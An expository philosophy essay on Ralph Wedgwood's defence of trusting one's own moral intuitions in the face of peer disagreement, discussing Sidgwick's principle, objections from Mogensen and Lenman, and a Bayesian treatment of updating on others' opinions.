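# Ralph Wedgwood's defence of trusting one's own moral intuitions when others disagree

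## The problem: moral disagreement that neither ignorance nor irrationality explains

"The Moral Evil Demons", Ralph Wedgwood's chapter in Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010), is a paper in moral epistemology, the study of what makes a moral belief rational to hold. It concerns what a person should do with a moral belief on learning that somebody just as rational and well informed rejects it. Wedgwood argues that the person may sometimes keep the belief.

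Much of the wider debate is about epistemic peers. Feldman and Warfield call two people peers when they have all the same evidence and are equally able to interpret it. For example, two economists with the same training might study the same figures and still expect interest rates to move in opposite directions. Conciliationists hold that once each economist learns of the other's view, they must move towards it or suspend judgment. Defenders of steadfastness hold that people in this position may sometimes rationally keep their original view, though no one in the volume maintains that it is always safe to ignore a peer.

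Moral questions involve intuitions, which the economists' case leaves out. A moral intuition is a state in which a moral claim strikes someone as true although the person has not inferred it from anything else. Someone can have an intuition without believing it, just as a stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight. Wedgwood takes no position on whether intuitions count as evidence, which is partly why he rarely uses the word "peer". If they do count, two people with different intuitions have different evidence and so are not peers in the editors' sense. He instead describes his cases as ones in which the two people were equally rational in the thinking that led to their opinions and are equally well informed about the non-moral facts.

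The problem arises for anyone who rejects relativism, the view that two people who disagree about a moral question may both be right. If relativism is false, at least one party to every moral disagreement holds a false belief. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman have argued that their view explains actual moral disagreement better than its rivals do. Wedgwood sets that dispute aside, noting Judith Thomson's reply that many social and psychological mechanisms could distort people's moral views. He also grants the anti-relativist that it is rational to form moral beliefs from one's intuitions, so long as these cohere reasonably well with one's other moral beliefs. The remaining problem is to explain why learning about the disagreement does not destroy whatever justification the intuitions supplied.

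### The moral evil demon

Much moral disagreement arises because one side has the facts wrong or reasons in a self-serving way. Wedgwood picks an example that may have neither explanation, which is whether it is wrong to eat meat for pleasure when one could stay alive and well without it. Suppose two people agree about what a chicken can feel, how the farmer killed it and what a healthy diet requires. One has the intuition that a capacity for pain and suffering is enough to give a creature a status that rules out killing it for the pleasure of eating it. The other has the intuition that the reasons against killing an animal are much weaker when the animal has neither rational thought nor the potential to develop it. Each reasons carefully from that intuition, and they arrive at opposite principles. More facts about chickens would not resolve their disagreement. Wedgwood thinks the same may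 be true of disputes about the moral status of early embryos, about duties to species and ecosystems, and about how to balance individual rights against collective security.

If relativism is false, at least one of these two people has misleading intuitions. That need not involve any irrationality, any more than seeing an optical illusion does. Sometimes the person in error can discover it by reflection, because the misleading intuitions clash with one another. But they may fit together just as well as the other person's do, and then further reflection won't reveal the error, because it will draw on the same intuitions. Wedgwood calls the source of such intuitions, whether upbringing, culture or character, a "moral evil demon", meaning a cause of moral error that leaves the error "undetectable by ordinary means to the one who is deceived".

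The name "moral evil demon" alludes to Descartes, who imagined a demon that deceives its victim with systematically false sensory experiences. That demon is a fantasy, and real hallucinations and illusions don't fit with the rest of what a person sees and touches, so ordinary checking exposes them. But if even one disagreement like the one about meat involves two equally coherent sets of intuitions, a moral evil demon has deceived someone. We can know this without knowing who the victim is, which is why Wedgwood sees "a good chance that the moral evil demons are actual".

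If you suspect that moral evil demons are about, it may seem that you should doubt your own moral beliefs. Your situation seems like that of someone in a prison who has strong reason to suspect that the staff routinely anaesthetise sleeping inmates, remove their brains and put the brains in vats. If you were in that prison, you should surely doubt that there is a guard in blue standing in front of you.

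Wedgwood thinks the two cases differ in whether the belief is safe. A belief is safe, roughly, if the believer could not easily have gone wrong by forming it in that way. Philosophers put this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been and are "nearby" when they differ little from the actual world. Your belief in the prison is unsafe because there is a nearby world in which the staff came for you last night and you have the same experience and form the same belief, but no guard is there. By contrast, if it is true that people may eat humanely killed chickens purely for pleasure, it is true in every world except perhaps some very remote ones, such as worlds where chickens are as intelligent as four-year-old children. So there is no nearby world in which you believe it falsely. The same holds for the opposite belief, if that is the true one.

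This kind of safety is easy to have, since somebody who settled the question by tossing a coin and happened to get it right would have it too. Wedgwood therefore considers a stronger definition, on which similar methods must also not lead to false beliefs in similar propositions in nearby worlds. He replies that your upbringing, brain chemistry and culture may in fact have been benign, and that if a demon had shaped you, your whole life would have gone differently, so that world is not a nearby one. This reply is less convincing. Two sisters from one household can disagree about meat, and the one who is right could perhaps have been wrong without living a wholly different life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), several later philosophers have developed a sceptical argument along these lines: other people have reached the contrary belief while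 the moral facts stayed the same, and if they used your methods, you could easily have reached it too. But it is hard to define "same method" and "easily" precisely enough to make this argument work. Wedgwood needs only the modest claim that a reason to believe in moral evil demons is not automatically a reason to think one's own beliefs unsafe, and these objections do not refute it.

### Sidgwick's principle

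The suspicion persists, however, and Wedgwood tries to explain why. People who realise that such demons may be at work feel that they must rule out being victims themselves, without relying on the intuitions under suspicion. They cannot do this, because any argument that their moral intuitions are reliable will itself draw on moral intuitions. A merely possible demon would be enough to raise this worry, but the actual cases also involve actual people who disagree. Wedgwood therefore proposes that the sceptical argument rests on a principle about disagreement, which he names after the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. According to this principle, if you have a belief about some question and then learn that another thinker disagrees with you, rationality requires you to suspend judgment on that question unless you have independent grounds for thinking that person less reliable about it than you are.

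Grounds are independent when they don't rely on the reasoning or intuition in dispute. In a disagreement about eating chickens, the other person's false beliefs about slaughterhouses would count as independent grounds, but their being wrong about eating chickens would not. The principle is demanding because it applies even to a single dissenter, and you need no positive reason to think that person as good a judge as you are. Lacking a reason to think them worse is enough. Adam Elga, David Christensen and Richard Feldman have recently defended broadly similar principles.

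Sidgwick claimed less than Wedgwood's quotation suggests. The quoted passage comes from Book III, chapter XI of *The Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907), which lists four conditions for the highest attainable certainty in an apparently self-evident proposition. Its terms must be clear, its self-evidence must withstand careful reflection, it must be consistent with other such propositions, and other people must not deny it. On the last condition, Sidgwick writes that if someone disagrees with him and he has no more reason to suspect error in the other person's mind than in his own, comparing the two judgments reduces him "temporarily to a state of neutrality". Wedgwood's quotation omits "temporarily" and stops before the next sentence, in which Sidgwick describes the result as "not exactly suspense of judgment" and more like an alternation between affirming the claim and being neutral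 about it.

The explicit demand for independent grounds comes from a different text, Sidgwick's *Further on the criteria of truth and error*. Sidgwick says there that a philosopher who cannot independently prove that the dissenter has an inferior faculty must accept "a loss of confidence", which again falls short of suspending judgment. Wedgwood says he is leaving interpretation aside, so the mismatch is no great fault. Still, one could reject the principle named after Sidgwick and keep most of what Sidgwick wrote.

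With the principle in place, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Relativism is false, so whenever two people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is mistaken.
2. On many moral questions, people who are equally rational and equally well informed about the non-moral facts have formed opposite beliefs, before learning of each other, only because they began from different and equally coherent intuitions.
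3. In such a case neither person has independent grounds for thinking the other less reliable.
4. Anyone who learns that another person disagrees must suspend judgment, unless they have independent grounds for thinking that person less reliable (Sidgwick's principle).
5. So anyone who learns of such a disagreement about a moral question must suspend judgment on it.

Better information, better reasoning or greater coherence would each be an independent ground for thinking the other person mistaken, but the second premise excludes all three. One can then object only that the other person's intuitions are misleading, and one must rely on one's own intuitions to say so. The first premise is not strictly part of the deduction, but it is needed because a relativist could accept that people differ without thinking anyone is mistaken.

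Wedgwood assumes the first premise, grants the second and third, and rejects the fourth. He argues that one can have fundamental trust in one's own present intuitions, forming beliefs directly from them without first having reasons to think them reliable, but cannot have it in anyone else's. He seeks a general reply because the problem also arises outside morality. An atheist and a deist who disagree about whether the universe needs a first cause may both be rational, as may two philosophers with rival theories of vague language. In at least some such disputes, people are as unwilling to change their minds as they are in moral ones.

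### Whether such disagreements exist

The second premise is partly an empirical claim, and Wedgwood does little to establish it. He argues that there is no compelling reason to rule out such disagreements, takes them to be possible, and adds that some may actually exist. For the disagreement about meat, he refers readers to a longer argument by Richard Miller. This would be weak support if he were arguing for scepticism, but he is arguing against it, so granting the premise only makes his task harder.

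Richard Boyd, in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), comes close to denying that any moral disagreement is left unexplained by ignorance or irrationality. He holds that, given prevailing standards of moral argument, people's judgments about non-moral facts almost entirely determine their moral judgments about actual cases. He calls this rational supervenience. On his view, almost all ordinary moral disagreement would disappear if people agreed on the non-moral facts, including facts about human nature, how economies and political systems work, and whether there are any gods. He allows a few exceptions among actual cases. In most of these, he suspects, the disputed question has no determinate answer, so neither side is right. He attributes the rest to blameless inadequacies in method or theoretical understanding.

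Wedgwood replies in a note that it is not clear what reason Boyd has for accepting this. That is a little too quick, because Boyd does outline a reason. He says that on all the plausible rival moral theories, differences of moral opinion derive from differences over non-moral fact. But he leaves the full case to a longer work, then forthcoming, and the essay contains little that a doubter could check. His last exception is also a concession, since a person who has the non-moral facts right but goes wrong through a blameless inadequacy of understanding looks much like the victim of a moral evil demon.

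In *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, Nicholas Smyth (2019) later attacked the whole strategy of explaining moral disagreement by ignorance of fact. Smyth points out that some apparently factual claims have a moral judgment built into them. Claims about who is a "person" do in arguments about abortion, and claims about who is "human" often do too. The twelfth-century abbot Peter the Venerable professed to doubt whether a Jew could really be human, but he addressed the passage to Jews, so he can hardly have thought them incapable of following it. His complaint was that they denied the divinity of Christ. They did deny it, so correcting his facts would not have changed his view.

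People also tend to supply factual reasons for moral views they hold on other grounds. Supporters of the death penalty cite deterrence, but Smyth doubts that many people on either side would switch if they learned that the other side was right about deterrence. He also gives a rough calculation, which assumes that gut intuition explains 75 per cent of moral beliefs. He regards this as a cautious reading of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. On that assumption, intuition explains both beliefs in about 56 per cent of conflicting pairs (0.75 × 0.75), and non-moral beliefs explain both in only about 6 per cent (0.25 × 0.25). The multiplication also treats the two parties' beliefs as statistically independent, so the exact figures matter little.

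Smyth also criticises Wedgwood, who in 2014 attributed Aristotle's defence of slavery to a false belief that non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that slavery was in their interests. Smyth objects that Wedgwood gives no evidence that the factual belief produced the moral one. All this only partly supports the second premise. If most moral beliefs come from intuition, differences of intuition will explain many disagreements. But someone who finds a new reason for the same view each time the last one fails is not a good example of procedural rationality, and the premise requires both people to be procedurally rational.

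Field studies do not settle the matter either. In work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 1954, Richard Brandt found that the Hopi people differed from white Americans in basic moral attitudes, and he thought non-moral beliefs could not explain the differences. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias drew on research by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett into a "culture of honour" in the American South, where custom allows a harsh response to a small insult. Cohen and Nisbett traced this culture to settlers from herding societies, in which a reputation for violent retaliation helped protect cattle from thieves. If the Southerners are the ones in error, this history is a very strong candidate for a moral evil demon. But Doris and Plakias offer their conclusion tentatively, and Simon Fitzpatrick has replied that such differences might not survive if both groups made their moral beliefs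 coherent, as the second premise requires. Philosophers also disagree about which influences count as distortions (emotion is a contested case), so the encyclopedia treats any confident estimate as premature.

The second premise refers to beliefs that the two people formed before they met, and this wording avoids a difficulty for the sceptic. Risberg and Tersman (2019), in *A New Route from Moral Disagreement to Moral Skepticism*, consider disagreements that would persist between people free of every distorting factor, and ask whether holding firm against a peer is such a factor. If it is, undistorted people would stop disagreeing as soon as they learned of each other, so there are no disagreements of this kind. If it is not, both parties may be justified, and scepticism does not follow. A sceptic who relies on Sidgwick's principle faces the same difficulty, and so cannot describe two perfectly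 rational people who know all about each other and go on disagreeing.

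## Why one's own intuitions play a role that other people's cannot

To reject Sidgwick's principle, Wedgwood has to explain why your own intuition about eating chickens should count differently for you than the intuition of someone who disagrees. His explanation rests on two assumptions about rationality in general.

One of Wedgwood's premises is internalism, the view that what it is rational for you to believe depends only on your internal mental states. He does not count knowing among these, because you can know something only if it is true. So if one person sees a guard in blue and another has an indistinguishable hallucination of one, and the rest of their mental lives match, both are equally rational in believing that a guard is there. Likewise, the victim of a moral evil demon can be as rational as someone whose intuitions are accurate.

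The other assumption is that there are both special and general epistemic principles. A special principle concerns how to respond to one kind of mental state. Wedgwood's examples are that it is rational to take sensory experiences, apparent memories and moral intuitions at face value unless you have a special reason for doubt. A general principle, such as logical consistency, applies to every belief. General principles are not enough, because they relate beliefs to one another, and an experience or an intuition is not yet a belief. Sidgwick's principle is also special, since it gives a fixed significance to beliefs about what other people believe. But Wedgwood thinks general principles can already deal with those beliefs, so anyone who wants an extra rule for them has to explain why it is needed.

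### The argument from direct guidance

Wedgwood argues that you can have fundamental trust in your own intuitions but not in anyone else's. Fundamental trust is trust without prior evidence of reliability.

1. Nobody could have any beliefs at all without fundamental trust in some source.
2. Whatever makes it rational to change a belief must be able to guide the person directly towards that change.
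3. Only your own current intuitions can guide you directly. Another person's intuitions reach you only through your beliefs about them.
4. Your beliefs about another person's intuitions are too different from intuitions to play the same role in your reasoning.
5. So it can be rational to have fundamental trust in your own current intuitions, but you cannot have the same trust in another person's.

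The first premise is hard to deny. If you needed independent reasons to trust every source, those reasons would have to come from some source too, and you could never begin. But this doesn't show that moral intuitions are among the sources to trust. Someone could trust their senses and memory without independent reasons and still form no moral beliefs. Here Wedgwood relies on what he has already granted the anti-relativist, that it is rational to form moral beliefs from intuitions.

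Wedgwood derives the second premise from internalism. Suppose your sister finds it obvious that killing chickens for pleasure is wrong but has never mentioned it. Her intuition has no effect on your thinking, so it cannot make it rational for you to change your mind. If she tells you, you form a belief about her intuition, and this belief can guide you, though the intuition itself still can't.

On this view, your own past and future intuitions are in the same position as other people's. You can base a new belief on your memory of once finding something wrong, but not directly on the past intuition itself. Long-held beliefs that came from past intuitions can still guide you, but you can base a new belief directly on an intuition only while you are having it.

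Wedgwood doesn't derive the fourth premise. He says the two kinds of state are so different that it is "implausible" to give them exactly the same role. He also observes that an intuition immediately inclines you to believe its content, whereas a belief about somebody else's intuition does not. That is true of most people, but someone brought up to defer to a priest might immediately feel inclined to believe whatever the priest intuits. We would still want to know whether the deference was rational.

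A difference in role also doesn't show that other people's intuitions give weaker support than one's own. Seeing rain through the window is a very different state from believing that a careful friend has reported rain, yet either can fully justify taking an umbrella. Wedgwood needs the further claim that a belief about your sister's intuition, without any evidence that she is reliable, supports a moral belief less well than having the intuition yourself would. Those who think we should trust other people's intuitions as much as our own deny this.

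In chapter 11 of *The Nature of Normativity* (2007), Wedgwood described his position as holding that it is rational to have an "egocentric bias" in forming beliefs. He still thinks the phrase is accurate in a sense, but says it may have encouraged two misreadings. One is that your intuition and your sister's are the same kind of evidence and you may give yours extra weight, like a committee member who counts their own vote twice. Wedgwood calls this a "travesty" of his view, because he thinks the two intuitions play different roles in your reasoning and so should not be weighed against each other.

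The other misreading is that Wedgwood lets you reason, "I'm me, so I'm probably right." He finds this absurd, and says he has no reason to think that an intuition is more reliable because it is his. When you have an intuition about killing chickens, you are thinking about the killing, not about yourself. He defends reasoning more like "this is probably wrong, she thinks it isn't, so she is probably mistaken". This answers the charge of conceit, but it will not satisfy a conciliationist, who objects to using the disputed intuition to judge the person who disputes it.

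### Whether trusting oneself means trusting everyone

Allan Gibbard offered a rationale for Sidgwick's principle in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He thinks that we cannot function as thinkers without fundamental trust in our own judgments, and he gives two reasons for thinking that this commits us to fundamental trust in everyone else's judgments too. If we did owe everyone this trust, another person's opinion would always carry some weight unless we had independent grounds for discounting it.

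Gibbard's first reason is that the only rational ground for trusting your own beliefs is that they are beliefs, not that they are yours, so you should trust other people's as well. Wedgwood replies that you may not need fundamental trust in all your own beliefs. It may be enough to trust some entrenched background beliefs, together with states such as experiences, memories and intuitions. If you don't trust your own beliefs merely because they are beliefs, you have no such trust to extend to other people's.

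Wedgwood also considers a version of Gibbard's argument that replaces beliefs with moral intuitions. He agrees that some feature of your intuitions must explain why it is rational to trust them. But he says part of that feature is that you can base a belief on them directly, which you cannot do with other people's intuitions. His reply therefore depends on the argument from direct guidance, including its fourth premise.

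The second reason is that you acquired a great many of your beliefs from other people while growing up. If you stopped trusting others, you would have to rebuild all your beliefs without their help, which is practically impossible. C. A. J. Coady used a similar argument in *Testimony* (1992) to defend the principle of credulity, according to which it is rational to believe what people tell you unless you have a special reason to suspect them. Coady points out that children master a language only by believing most of what they hear, much of it uncritically.

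Wedgwood answers both philosophers by distinguishing between keeping an old belief and forming a new one. Perhaps children must be credulous and adults may keep relying on what they learned that way, but it does not follow that adults should form new beliefs in the same way. Keeping the results of a method while declining to use it is a little awkward, but nobody in this debate recommends the alternative, which is to start again from nothing, as Descartes tried to do.

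Richard Foley developed a related argument in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001). He also thinks that we rely on our own faculties without prior evidence that they are reliable. He argues that it would be inconsistent to trust ourselves and not other people, because we took our basic concepts from them, we grew up in similar surroundings, and our minds work in broadly similar ways.

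Wedgwood's chapter doesn't discuss Foley, but his reply to Gibbard and Coady applies to the part of Foley's argument about upbringing. The part about similarity threatens Wedgwood's view less than it seems to. Andreas Mogensen (2016) points out in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* that Foley accepts disagreement as evidence that two people's faculties are not alike. If you trust your sister because she resembles you, you have less reason to trust her on questions where she differs from you. Foley's argument therefore supports a broadly steadfast position.

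Elizabeth Fricker rejects even this much, arguing in *Epistemic trust in oneself and others* that there is no rational presumption that other people are trustworthy, and that we have to find out by observation whom to trust and when. Fricker takes Foley to claim an a priori connection between trust in oneself and trust in others, one we could know without investigating the world, while Mogensen emphasises the empirical facts in Foley's argument. The two readings may be compatible, if the demand for consistency is a priori and facts about similarity determine when it applies.

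### Mogensen's case for equal trust

Mogensen argues for a stronger conclusion than Foley's. He defends a principle he calls Parity of Trust: if you know that another person has a moral intuition, you have as much prima facie justification for believing its content as you would if the intuition were yours. Other information can override this justification. But if two people's intuitions conflict, neither has made any other mistake, and nothing else supports either side, Mogensen thinks both should normally suspend judgment.

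A milder principle would require you to concede only when you have evidence that the other person's intuitions are reliable on questions of the relevant kind. Mogensen doesn't think this principle can show that we must suspend judgment when intuitions conflict. We usually judge people's moral reliability by how often they agree with us, so a new disagreement gives us a reason to think them less reliable. It may also be unclear which questions are of the relevant kind. Mogensen imagines two people who agree about everything in ethics except whether consensual incest is wrong. Their agreement elsewhere evidently does not predict agreement about incest, so it may be poor evidence that either is reliable about it. He concludes that conflicts of intuition require suspending judgment only if something like Parity of Trust is true. If Wedgwood can resist that principle, then on Mogensen's reasoning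 the sceptic has no other basis for requiring us to suspend judgment.

Mogensen recognises that Wedgwood's view depends on the difference between having an intuition and having evidence that someone has one, and that it does not favour you because of who you are. He therefore tests it with a case he calls Dancing Intuitions, in which one person's intuitions at different times disagree.

The example uses Judith Thomson's Loop Case. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track that loops back towards them. It would hit one person on the loop, and the collision would stop it before it reached the five. You read the description carefully, and it strikes you that turning the trolley is permissible. You go for a cigarette and forget about trolleys. When you come back, you read the description again with equal care, and now it strikes you that turning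 the trolley would be wrong. You remember your earlier reaction.

Mogensen thinks you should suspend judgment. He stipulates that your mind was not working on the problem unconsciously during the break, so you have no reason to prefer the later verdict. But on Wedgwood's view, the earlier intuition is no longer present, and your memory of it gives you no reason to believe its content unless you have independent evidence that it was reliable. Without such evidence, it seems, you may trust your present intuition. To avoid this result, Mogensen proposes that a person's past, present and future intuitions all carry the same weight, other things being equal.

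Wedgwood might try to explain the case through general principles alone, with no special rule about past intuitions. He could say that you have had two contrary intuitions about the Loop Case, so at most half of them are right, which looks like ordinary evidence that you are unreliable about it. Mogensen replies that the same calculation applies to two people. If you and your sister have contrary intuitions, at most half of them are right, and you would have to suspend judgment there too. Wedgwood could answer that your own two intuitions belong together because one method produced them. But it is hardly plausible that you have a separate method for the Loop Case, so the doubt should then spread to your verdicts on every trolley case, whereas it seems to affect only this one.

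This reply is clever but not decisive. A method can be less reliable on some questions than on others, and wavering on a question is a sign that the method is less reliable there. If the last letter on an optician's chart looks like an E and then, a moment later, like an F, you should doubt your reading of that letter but not of the large ones at the top, although you read them all with the same eyes.

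In Dancing Intuitions, you also know more than you do in most disagreements between people. You know that the same person considered the same description with the same care a few minutes apart, and that nothing relevant happened in between. This gives you a good ordinary reason to think the earlier intuition is about as reliable as the present one. You seldom know anything like this about another person, so Wedgwood can recommend suspending judgment here without recommending it in every conflict of intuition. He must accept that someone with no beliefs about their own reliability could trust their latest intuition. Mogensen would think that wrong, but such a person would be so unusual that it is hard to have a firm opinion about the case.

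Wedgwood imagines that you learn you will one day have the intuition that it is admirably tough-minded for the police to torture people they suspect of serious crimes. He thinks this information alone makes it rational to expect your moral intuitions to get worse. You can reach that conclusion without setting aside your present intuition about torture.

Mogensen agrees that you may dismiss the future intuition but gives a different reason, following an approach of David Christensen's. Either your present self or your future self must be badly mistaken. You know enough about your present self to rule out obvious bias and poor judgment, but you know almost nothing about what will happen to you before you come to admire torture. You can therefore conclude that your future self is probably the one mistaken, without assuming that torture is wrong. In Dancing Intuitions, by contrast, you know that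 only a cigarette came between the two intuitions.

The two explanations have different implications if you learn that your later self will be sober, well informed and careful, and will still admire the torture. On Mogensen's account, you would then lose most of your reason for dismissing that intuition, and you should move towards suspending judgment about whether the police may torture suspects. Wedgwood could still say that the intuition itself is a sign of corruption. Many people will prefer this answer, but somebody who now admires torture and learns that they will later abhor it could use the same reasoning to dismiss the improvement.

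### Why Mogensen gives identity no weight

You could trust your own past and future intuitions as much as your present ones without extending the same trust to other people's. Mogensen knows of nobody who explicitly defends this position, though he thinks Robert Pasnau comes close by giving self-trust a value of its own. Mogensen argues against the position with a case adapted from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity.

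Suppose that a future person is you if that person's memories, character and other psychological features continue from yours, and nobody else's do so equally well. If surgeons transplanted each half of your brain into a different body, two people would wake up with your memories. Neither would be you, because they are distinct people with equal claims to be you. Now suppose you are fatally injured and know that surgeons will successfully transplant one half of your brain. You also know that the recipient will have the intuition that turning the trolley in the Loop Case is permissible, but you don't know whether the other half will be transplanted too.

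If identity matters, learning that there will be no second transplant gives you a reason to believe that turning the trolley is permissible, because the intuition will be yours. You lose that reason if you learn that there will be a second transplant, even if the second person will have the same intuition. Mogensen finds this bizarre, which seems right.

One could reply that psychological connection matters, rather than identity. Such connection comes in degrees and can hold between different people. Mogensen answers with the case of a gullible listener who believes every intuition a speaker reports, without having any reason to. Mogensen argues that a psychological connection need only involve a reliable causal route from one mind to another, and that testimony is such a route. Each belief the listener accepts therefore connects the two a little more closely. If connection justified trust,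 the listener would gain reasons to believe the speaker just by having believed the speaker without reason. Even if those reasons were slight, it would be strange if repeating an irrational method could make it rational.

Mogensen infers that no relation a person bears to themselves can justify trusting all their own intuitions without giving equal trust to other people's. He has ruled out the two most natural candidates, but not all the others. The brain-division and gullible-listener cases do not count against Wedgwood's view, which gives no special weight to identity or psychological connection. On that view, someone who knows about a future intuition merely knows about it, whoever will have it. Mogensen's objection to Wedgwood depends instead on Dancing Intuitions.

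### Coherent sadists and the reliability of intuition

The argument from direct guidance is about what can guide a person, and has no bearing on how well it does so. Wedgwood had earlier tried to connect intuition with truth. In *How We Know What Ought to Be* (2006), he argued that normative intuitions, meaning intuitions about what one ought to do or value, are fallible but essentially have "a certain weak connection to the truth". In his 2007 book, he held that these intuitions come from dispositions that are part of being able to choose, admire or desire anything at all. He took these dispositions to be essentially rational and therefore, in normal conditions, reliable indicators of what is worth choosing or admiring.

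In *Uggles and Muggles*, James Lenman (2010) attacks this account with a story about a planet called Ug. Its inhabitants, the Uggles, have language, good senses and a sound grasp of how to achieve their aims. Their main aim is to torture Huggles, simple creatures that feel pain, and they admire skill at this above all else. Their convictions remain stable under the most searching reflection. An Uggle philosopher, Ralph Ugwood, argues in his book *The Nature of Normativity* that admiration is an essentially rational disposition. He admires a colleague who invents new torments for Huggles, and infers that the colleague's work really is admirable.

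If the argument works for Wedgwood, it should also work for Ugwood, whose conclusion is false. Wedgwood cannot say that conditions on Ug are abnormal, because these intuitions are normal for Uggles. He could say that the Uggles' word "admirable" expresses a different concept from ours, but then we would not be disagreeing with them when we call the torture hateful, and we surely are. If they have our concept and misapply it, then having the concept does not ensure that one's intuitions respond to what is really admirable. Wedgwood could also deny that Uggles are possible, but we seem to understand them well enough. He has some room to reply because he claims only a "weak" connection to truth. Still, a connection weak enough to hold on Ug would do little to reassure someone who wonders whether their own intuitions about chickens are accurate.

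Lenman also questions the comparison between intuitions and the senses. Our senses agree with one another and with other people's reports, they get us to food when we are hungry, and science can explain how they work. He finds no similar support for the idea that intuitions detect moral facts. Lenman is an expressivist, who takes moral judgments to express attitudes, so he can accept our reliance on intuition without accepting moral facts. Wedgwood does not have that option. The comparison also matters to the 2010 chapter, because its special principles put moral intuitions alongside sensory experience and memory.

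Wedgwood published a reply to Lenman in the same journal, but the 2010 chapter does not depend on the details of the earlier account. The Uggles are clear examples of victims of a moral evil demon. If rationality depends only on internal mental states, their belief that torturing Huggles is admirable can be both rational and false. Wedgwood says the same about the mistaken party's belief in a moral disagreement. He would also have to say that an Uggle who heard our objections might sometimes be rational to keep that belief.

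The Uggles do threaten the explanation of why moral intuitions deserve fundamental trust. Wedgwood's 2007 book also offered a practical reason for trusting the senses. We could not act without beliefs about our surroundings, so we have to trust some way of forming them. But he recognised that this does not favour the senses over reading tea leaves. A parallel argument about morality would have the same weakness, since our need for some moral beliefs does not show that intuition is the right way to form them.

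## What learning of a disagreement should do to one's confidence

Suppose your intuition about eating chickens deserves your trust. You then learn that your sister has the opposite intuition, and you have to decide how much to change your mind. Sidgwick's principle is a special rule for such cases. Wedgwood thinks we don't need one, because another person's opinion is ordinary empirical information.

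Wedgwood compares another person's opinion to the colour of litmus paper. When the paper turns red in a liquid, you conclude that the liquid is an acid, but nobody thinks that rationality includes a basic rule about litmus paper. You draw the conclusion because you already had a conditional belief, which was your confidence that the liquid was an acid on the supposition that the paper turned red. You have conditional beliefs about people too. You probably expect them to be right about what they can see in front of them, but much less so about quantum mechanics unless they are physicists. Wedgwood suggests that such beliefs could completely determine how you should respond to other people's opinions.

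The general principle he favours for revising beliefs is Jeffrey conditionalization, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed. On the standard Bayesian account, you learn by becoming certain of a piece of evidence. You then adopt the degrees of belief you previously had on the supposition that the evidence was true. But an intuition rarely makes anyone certain. Jeffrey's rule lets an experience or intuition raise your confidence in a claim p to some level short of certainty, and then works out the effect on any other claim q:

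new P(q) = P(q given p) × new P(p) + P(q given not-p) × new P(not-p)

Let p be the claim that it is wrong to kill chickens for pleasure, and q the same claim about fish. Your confidence in p is 0.5. You give q a probability of 0.9 if p is true and 0.2 if it is false, so your confidence in q is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. Then an intuition about chickens raises your confidence in p to 0.8. The two conditional probabilities keep their old values, so your confidence in q should rise to 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76. This rule for updating q doesn't determine how far the intuition should raise your confidence in p, which is why Wedgwood still needs a special principle about intuitions.

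Wedgwood argues that this approach is economical, since it needs no special principle about disagreement, and that it accounts for the range of sensible responses to disagreement. It makes sense to defer to a friend about the friend's own private life, and to ignore someone who corrects your grammar after studying your native language for a few months. In cases between these, it makes sense to move part of the way toward the other person's view.

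The third advantage is that it sometimes allows people to be intransigent. Your conditional beliefs can draw on everything in your mind, including your view of the disputed question, so what a person believes can lower your opinion of their judgment. Wedgwood gives no figures, but suppose you are 95 per cent sure that the police may not torture suspects, and you think a colleague has a 90 per cent chance of being right about this, whatever the truth is. The colleague then says they may. Either you are right and the colleague is wrong (0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095), or you are wrong and the colleague is right (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045). The chance that the colleague is right has fallen from 90 per cent to about 32 per cent, because you had expected them to be right mainly by agreeing with you. Your confidence in your own view has also fallen, from 95 per cent to about 68 per cent, so you can keep your view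 while still taking the disagreement into account.

Wedgwood adds that many people hold firm when others disagree without thinking themselves irrational, and that fewer of them are irrational on his approach than on Sidgwick's principle. This is weak support for his approach, since conciliationists already believe that most people are too stubborn.

### Two definitions of an epistemic peer

Wedgwood says that whether you can demote someone in this way after first regarding them as a peer depends on what "peer" means. He offers two definitions in terms of probability. On the first, you regard your sister as a peer if you think she is as likely as you are to be right about the question. On the second, you regard her as a peer if you think that, if the two of you disagree, she is as likely as you are to be right.

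If she is your peer on the second definition, learning that you disagree cannot make it rational to think her more likely to be mistaken, because your assessment already allowed for disagreement. Wedgwood accepts this, and says very few people are your peers in this demanding sense. If she is your peer only on the first definition, he thinks the disagreement may give you sufficient reason to stop regarding her as a peer.

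The two definitions are closer than he suggests, as a little arithmetic that is not in his chapter shows. Assume that you and your sister each have a definite yes-or-no belief, and that one set of probabilities covers you both. When you agree, you are either both right or both wrong. Any difference between your overall chances of being right must therefore come from cases where you disagree:

P(you are right) − P(she is right) = P(only you are right) − P(only she is right)

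If you and she have exactly equal overall chances of being right, the left side is zero, so the right side is too. You are then equally likely to be right when you disagree, and she is your peer on both definitions.

If you and she are only roughly equal as judges, you may still be much more likely than she is to be right when you disagree. Suppose you have a 0.99 chance of being right, she has a 0.98 chance, and the chance that you disagree is 0.016. In 1,000 questions like this, you would expect to disagree on 16. You alone would be right on 13 of these, and she alone on 3. So you would be right in 81 per cent of your disagreements, though most people would call the two of you equally good judges.

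Wedgwood says that you might start out thinking another person "just as likely as you to be right" and still rationally demote them. On these assumptions, that can be true if he means roughly as likely, which is usually all that anyone can judge, but not if he means exactly as likely. A lead of one percentage point matters so much here only because disagreement is rare. If your chances of being right were 0.70 and 0.69, and you had a 0.4 chance of disagreeing, you would be right in only 51 per cent of disagreements. People expect disagreement about eating meat, so to be confident that your sister is the one mistaken, you must already have thought her much less likely than you to be right about it. Your main reason for thinking so may be your own view about meat.

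### The case for conceding

Conciliationists object to using that reason. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga uses the second definition of a peer and agrees with Wedgwood that your prior conditional beliefs should determine your response. But by "prior" he means the beliefs you have when you set aside your reasoning about the disputed question. He points out that without this restriction, he would merely be telling you to conditionalize on your new information. Wedgwood's advice is close to that, so the two disagree mainly about what you must set aside.

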